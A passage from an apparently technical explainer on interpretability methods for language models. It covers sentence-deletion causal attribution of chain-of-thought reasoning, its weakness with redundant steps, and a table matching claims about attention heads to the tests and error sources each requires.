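Explaining a particular answer is harder than showing that a head matters, because it requires identifying the parts of the text that led to the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem without using attention weights. The method divides a prompt and the model's reasoning into units such as sentences, removes one unit at a time, and measures how the probability of each later unit changes. It then fits a linear model that gives every earlier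 unit an importance score. The paper tests the method on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Removing sentences one at a time has the same weakness as disabling heads one at a time. If two reasoning steps state the same result, deleting only one of them may change nothing. Wei and colleagues also tested a version that removes some pairs. But a linear model adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent a case in which either step alone is enough.

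The table matches four kinds of claim with the tests each one needs. The distinction between where a head attends and what it carries follows the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which treats the two as separate units of a head.

| Claim | Test it requires | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls on certain tokens or offsets | Measure the attention weights and compare them with a baseline for position and text length | Sinks, averaging and the choice of prompts |
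| The model needs a head or connection for a task | Disable the head or block the connection, and do the same to random heads or connections | Backup heads, redundancy and unnatural activations |
| A head carries certain information | Include the value vectors, then replace the head's output with its output from a prompt where only that information differs, and see whether the answer changes to match | Other differences between the prompts |
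| The model gave an answer because of certain evidence | Change or remove the evidence, alone and in combination, then block the route by which it is supposed to reach the answer | Repeated evidence, other routes and unnatural text |
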